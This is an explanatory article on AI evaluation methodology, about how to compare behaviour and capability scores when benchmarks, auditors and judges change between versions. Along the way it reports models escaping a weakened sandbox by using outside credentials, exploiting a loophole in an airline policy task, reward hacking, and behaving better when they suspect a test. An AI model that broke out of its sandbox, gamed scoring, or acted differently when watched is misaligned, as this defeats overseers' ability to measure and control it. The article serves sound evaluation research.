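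Before this guidance appeared, benchmark developers often left out important information. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten open-source agent benchmarks and found that none met all of its reporting criteria. For eight of them, the developers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), gives advice that isn't limited to automated tests. It asks for the judge's prompt and model version, the target model's version and settings, and a confidence interval for almost every score. For 83 correct answers out of 100, for example, the interval is 74% to 89%. It also asks evaluators to disclose any relationship with the target model's developer.

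ISED also advises evaluators to withhold test questions about weapons, which could help someone build one, and methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, which could help people misuse it. It recommends keeping part of every test set private so that less of it ends up in models' training data. An evaluator can publish the recipe and a few examples, and give the full frozen material only to trusted bodies such as government institutes.

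Readers then have to trust that the private files haven't changed since the original test. Publishing a hash of each file when the score first appears would solve this. Anyone who later gets access to the files could recompute the hashes and compare them, as readers of Chen's paper can already do with its public archives.

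## Comparing scores taken months apart

Complete records let a reader check an old score, but they don't make it comparable with a new one. Suppose a company reports that its 2025 model showed a harmful behaviour in 20% of simulated conversations and its 2026 model in 14%. The new model may behave better, but the company may also have changed the simulated user, the scenarios or the judge in the meantime.

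Let $\mu_{mv}$ be the expected score of target model $m$ on version $v$ of the evaluation. If the company tested old model A on version 1 and new model B on version 2, the observed change is

$$S_{B2} - S_{A1} = (\mu_{B1} - \mu_{A1}) + (\mu_{B2} - \mu_{B1}) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\mu_{B1} - \mu_{A1}$ is the real difference between the models on the old test, and $\mu_{B2} - \mu_{B1}$ is the change in model B's score caused by the new version. The two reported scores aren't enough to separate these effects. The fall from 20% to 14% is equally consistent with a better model on an unchanged test and with two equally bad models and a milder test. More rollouts reduce only the noise. To separate the effects, the evaluator needs models that have taken both versions or scenarios that appear in both.

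### Why the test changes

Companies withdraw models, as Anthropic did with the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that played the customer in some early work with τ-bench. To guard against this in LLMEval-Fair, a 30-month series of exams, Zhang and colleagues tested dated versions of each target model and used GPT-4o as the judge throughout. They can keep the same judge only while OpenAI offers that version of GPT-4o. The question bank also grew during the study, so later models answered questions from a different pool.

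Developers also improve the models that run the conversations. Early versions of Petri's auditor asked leading questions and sometimes gave up after one refusal, so Anthropic rewrote its instructions. A more persistent auditor can bring out behaviour that earlier versions missed, which makes an unchanged target model score worse.

A new target model can expose a fault in an old scoring rule. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, an airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole, upgrading the passenger's cabin class and then changing the flight. The blogger thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's explanation that such solutions lowered the score because the correct response under the scoring rule was a refusal. Anthropic also found that a more explicit policy stopped the behaviour. Correcting the task in this way would raise the scores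 only of models that use the loophole.

Even an unchanged test can measure something different if newer models recognise it as a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

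Recognition could explain part of that fall. To explain the whole drop from 21% to 3.1%, it would have to suppress the behaviour in about 85% of the cases where the behaviour would otherwise occur. An experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 gives some idea of the effect's size. Anthropic reports, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that when it inhibited the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation, some misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. The effect may be larger in a more suspicious model.

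### How Petri changed

Petri shows how quickly a test with simulated users can change. The table compares Petri's set-up at launch, in version 2.0 three months later, and when Anthropic used it for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

| | Launch, October 2025 | Version 2.0, January 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 111 | 181 | Version 2.0's |
| Auditors | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 |
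| Judges | The same five models | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 |

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic replaced all the auditors and judges, but the version number stayed at 2.0. A reader who matches scores by version number alone would miss the change.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could bring out the behaviour, a number it calls largely arbitrary. Suppose 20 of the original 111 scenarios can bring out a behaviour, and a model averages 0.5 on those and 0 on the others. Its overall score is 10/111, or 0.090. If none of the 70 added scenarios can bring out the behaviour, the score falls to 10/181, or 0.055, although the model is the same. Every other model's score also falls by 39%, so the ranking doesn't change, but the new scores can't be compared with last year's.

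In version 2.0, Anthropic also tried to make the conversations more realistic. It rewrote many of the old scenarios, for instance by adding specific names and places, and introduced a classifier that prompts the auditor to redo implausible messages. It then ran ten target models with and without these changes, which provides the overlap needed to compare versions. For the Claude models, the two changes together led to a median reduction of 47.3% in how often models said they were being tested.

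Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took less unprompted initiative, meaning drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the opportunities for such actions now came later and among more routine material, so some models missed or ignored them. A drop on this measure between versions could therefore come from the changes to the scenarios, and its size would depend on the model. The experiment left out the 70 new scenarios, so it didn't measure their effect on the scores.

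Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026. An add-on called Dish lets evaluators use the system prompt and surrounding software of a real product. In a related experiment, Anthropic's research fellows gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its audits then won 32.8% of realism comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate of reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task) didn't change significantly. So a more realistic test doesn't always give a different score, though this result covers only one behaviour.

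### Scores in successive system cards

Anthropic uses a larger internal audit for its system cards. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary by an outside writer, reports 2,300 sessions per model, from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored better on this audit than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

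Comparisons within one card are sound if all the models faced the same scenarios, auditor and judge. Anyone who subtracts a score in the July card from one in the September card has to assume that none of these changed. Anthropic revises its tests between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to reflect new threats, and reported that the model's overall performance on safeguards was comparable to that of Sonnet 4.6. For the revised tests, that comparison holds only if Sonnet 4.6 was also run on them.

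### New versions of fixed benchmarks

Fixed benchmarks have the same problem whenever their makers revise them, and OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks showed how much may need revising. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and 53 on version 4.3. A later model that scored 57 on version 4.3 would be 4 points ahead of Astra, but a reader who knew only Astra's score of 61 would think it was 4 points behind.

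METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, or 11%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, or 56%. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so some of the difference between these increases may be chance. But no single conversion factor fits both models, so anyone converting a newer model's result to the old suite has to choose between very different factors.

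A published score can also change without a new version. Anthropic found leaked answers to some problems in BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for obscure facts. It blocked the leaks and reran the affected problems with Claude Opus 4.6. Eight of 11 answers were still correct. The other three may have depended on the leaks, or the model may have missed them by chance on the rerun.

### Linking two versions through old models

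If some old models are still available, an evaluator can run them on the new version and use them as anchors. In this invented example, the score is an elicitation rate. The evaluator has run three anchors on both versions, the old model only on the old version, and the new model only on the new one.

| Target model | Old version (%) | New version (%) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | 30 | 24 | −0.31 |
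| Anchor 2 | 24 | 19 | −0.30 |
| Anchor 3 | 12 | 9 | −0.32 |
| Old model | 20 | not run | |
| New model | not run | 14 | |

The anchors fell by 6, 5 and 3 percentage points. These falls differ because a rate that is already low has less room to fall. The log-odds of a rate $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, have no lower limit, and on that scale the three changes are almost equal, with an average of −0.31.

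To place the new model on the old scale, the evaluator converts its 14% to log-odds, adds back 0.31 and converts the result to a percentage:

$$\ln\frac{0.14}{0.86} + 0.31 \approx -1.51, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{1.51}} \approx 0.18.$$

The new model would have scored about 18% on the old version, where the old model scored 20%. So about 4 points of the apparent 6-point fall come from the milder test, and about 2 from the change of model.

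Comparisons that use a reference model depend on the choice of scale. LLMEval-Fair divides each model's score by that of Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, which scored 93.67. Suppose a harder set of questions lowers this reference score to 90. GPT-4o's score would fall from 82.5 to 79.3 if the ratio between the two scores stayed constant, but to 74.1 if both models' log-odds fell by the same amount. Showing which assumption is right requires several reference models with different scores.

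Dividing by the reference model's score also corrects for a harder question set only if the reference model answers that set. In the published table, Zhang and colleagues divide every score by 93.67, although each model had its own questions. This rescales the scores but doesn't compensate a model that drew harder questions. They note that a stronger reference model can replace the current one, with all the scores recalculated. That works as long as the absolute scores were comparable to begin with.

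### The error that linking adds

The estimated shift of 0.31 is uncertain because it comes from six measured rates. With $n$ independent rollouts, the standard error of a rate's log-odds is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. If each rate in the example comes from 500 rollouts, the average shift has a standard error of 0.10.

Without linking, the 6-point fall is 2.5 standard errors and passes the usual significance test. Linking reduces the estimated fall to 1.9 points, with a standard error of 3.0. Sampling noise from the two models alone would give a standard error of 2.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 4, so the company can't tell whether its new model is better.

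The calculation assumes that the new version shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount. If the true shifts vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the fall rises to about 4 points. Extra rollouts can't reduce the error from this variation, and extra anchors reduce it only a little, because the new model's own shift remains unknown. The three anchors' measured shifts also agree more closely in the table than an evaluator can expect, since with 500 rollouts per rate, chance alone would give them a standard deviation of about 0.17.

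All new models linked through the same anchors share the same error in the estimated shift, so this error hardly affects comparisons among them. It does affect comparisons with old models, and it accumulates over successive versions. Four links with independent errors of 0.10 each give a combined error of 0.20.

More rollouts of the anchors would reduce this error, but the evaluator can add them on the old version only while the models used as its simulated user and judge are still available. It is therefore best to run the anchors on both versions before a company withdraws those models.

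### Linking through scenarios, transcripts and direct comparisons

An evaluator can also keep a frozen set of scenarios in every version of the evaluation, with the same simulated user and judge. The evaluator runs new models on this set and compares their results with the stored results of old models, even if the old models are no longer available. However, a small frozen set gives imprecise comparisons. With 100 frozen scenarios run once each and rates near 20%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 5.7 percentage points, before any reduction from pairing results by scenario.

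If only the judge changes, the evaluator can use the new judge to rescore the old transcripts, even those of withdrawn target models. When several parts change, the evaluator can introduce them one at a time. The evaluator first rescores the stored transcripts with the new judge, then runs the anchors with the new simulated user in the old scenarios, and finally runs them in the new scenarios. This takes more runs, but it shows which change moved the scores.

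Some evaluators replace the test material continuously and never compare scores across versions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for text-to-image models in *DynT2I-Eval*. They argue that scores from different rounds are not directly comparable once the prompts change. Their system therefore gives two models the same new prompts, compares the images, and updates both models' ratings much as in chess. A harder prompt affects both models, and a new model gets its rating by competing against models that already have one.

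Wang and colleagues tested this by adding two models after the ranking had mostly settled. By round 250, one of them, FLUX.2-klein-4B, was third of 12 at following the prompt. Its rating had an uncertainty of 56 points, compared with 29 to 40 for the ten models that had been there from the start. The method works only if earlier models stay available as opponents, and it gives only relative positions. If every new model became less deceptive at the same pace, ratings from matches among them alone wouldn't show the improvement.

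### Item response theory

Educational testers have linked different versions of exams for decades, often with *item response theory*. A common form gives the probability that a person, or here a model, succeeds on an item:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ is the item's discrimination, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time when $a = 1$ and 88% when $a = 2$. For a harmful behaviour, "success" means that the behaviour appears, $\theta$ is the model's tendency towards it, and $b$ is how hard it is to bring out in that scenario.

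The log-odds of success are $a(\theta - b)$. If $a = 1$ and the new version makes every scenario 0.31 units harder, the log-odds fall by 0.31 for every model, as they roughly did for the anchors. When success rates are averaged over scenarios of different difficulty, the fall in log-odds is only approximately the same for every model.

The formula also shows why linking two versions requires some overlap. Adding the same number to every $\theta$ and every $b$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the versions have no models or scenarios in common, an evaluator can therefore shift every $\theta$ and $b$ in one version by any amount without making the fit worse. Anchors prevent this because their $\theta$ has to be the same in both versions, and frozen scenarios prevent it because their $b$ does.

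Epoch AI uses this idea in its Capabilities Index, which treats each whole benchmark as one item. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap. An old benchmark and a new one can therefore be on the same scale even if no model has been tested on both, as long as results on other benchmarks connect them. To fix the units, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

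All values in the index come from one joint calculation, so a model's value can change when new results arrive. It can also differ between organisations that use different data. Anthropic has its own internal version of the index, and a day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it changed the card's wording to distinguish this version from Epoch's public leaderboard.

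METR fits a similar curve to get its time horizons, measuring a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. The horizon is the time at which the curve passes 50%.

The simple formula represents each model's ability with one number, $\theta$. But a test with simulated customers may require a model to follow a policy, use tools and ask good questions, and a model can be good at one of these and bad at another. If a new version of the test has more tasks that depend on tools, the scores of models that are good with tools will rise relative to the others. A single $\theta$ can't describe that change, however many anchors there are.

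### Where linking goes wrong

When a new version affects models differently, the average shift in scores may be wrong for the model the evaluator wants to compare. Petri's changes to unprompted initiative affected models differently, and METR's new suite may have too. An evaluator can check for this by leaving out one anchor model at a time and predicting its new score from the others. Large errors mean that the link between the versions is unreliable.

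The check works best if the anchors resemble the new model. Anchors are older by definition, so they are often weaker and may be less likely to recognise a test. If the new version is more realistic and only the newest models recognised the old one as a test, the anchors' scores might hardly change. The evaluator would then estimate a shift near zero, even though the new model would have behaved much better on the old version.

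Frozen scenarios can also leak into training data. Suppose the anchors solve 50% of the frozen tasks and 45% of the new ones, a difference of 0.20 in log-odds. A new model that solves 65% of the new tasks should then solve about 69% of the frozen ones. If it solves 80%, it may have seen them in training, or it may be unusually good at that kind of task, so the gap is a reason to investigate and not proof of a leak. In a test for harmful behaviour, exposure could help a model recognise the scenarios and behave well in them.

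Open-weight anchors avoid the problem of withdrawal, but a panel of only these models may be a poor guide to how a new version affects the leading commercial models. An evaluator might therefore include both kinds and replace the commercial anchors one at a time.

### Stable anchors or new scenarios

A test that never changes gives the clearest trend, but it gradually stops distinguishing between models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 to be highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores had become hard to tell apart. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two. Replacing old tests helps, but the small difference suggests that new tests can saturate quickly too.

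A fixed set of scenarios for testing harmful behaviour can become uninformative once new models score close to zero on it. A low score might mean that the models are safer, that they recognise the scenarios, or that the scenarios no longer resemble the ways people misuse models. New scenarios are better for deciding whether to release a model, since that decision depends on current threats rather than last year's score.

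Ulurmak and Kurban propose evaluating panels of models over time with locked versions of the tests. This would show the trend. An evaluator could also run newer scenarios alongside the locked tests and report both results. The locked tests should stay private.

A cheaper option is to replace a quarter of the scenarios with each release. Consecutive versions then share three-quarters of their scenarios, so the link between their scores is fairly precise. After four releases none of the original scenarios remain, so comparing scores with the first version requires a chain of four links. If each link adds an independent error of 0.05 in log-odds, the chain has an error of 0.10, the same as for the single link in the invented example.
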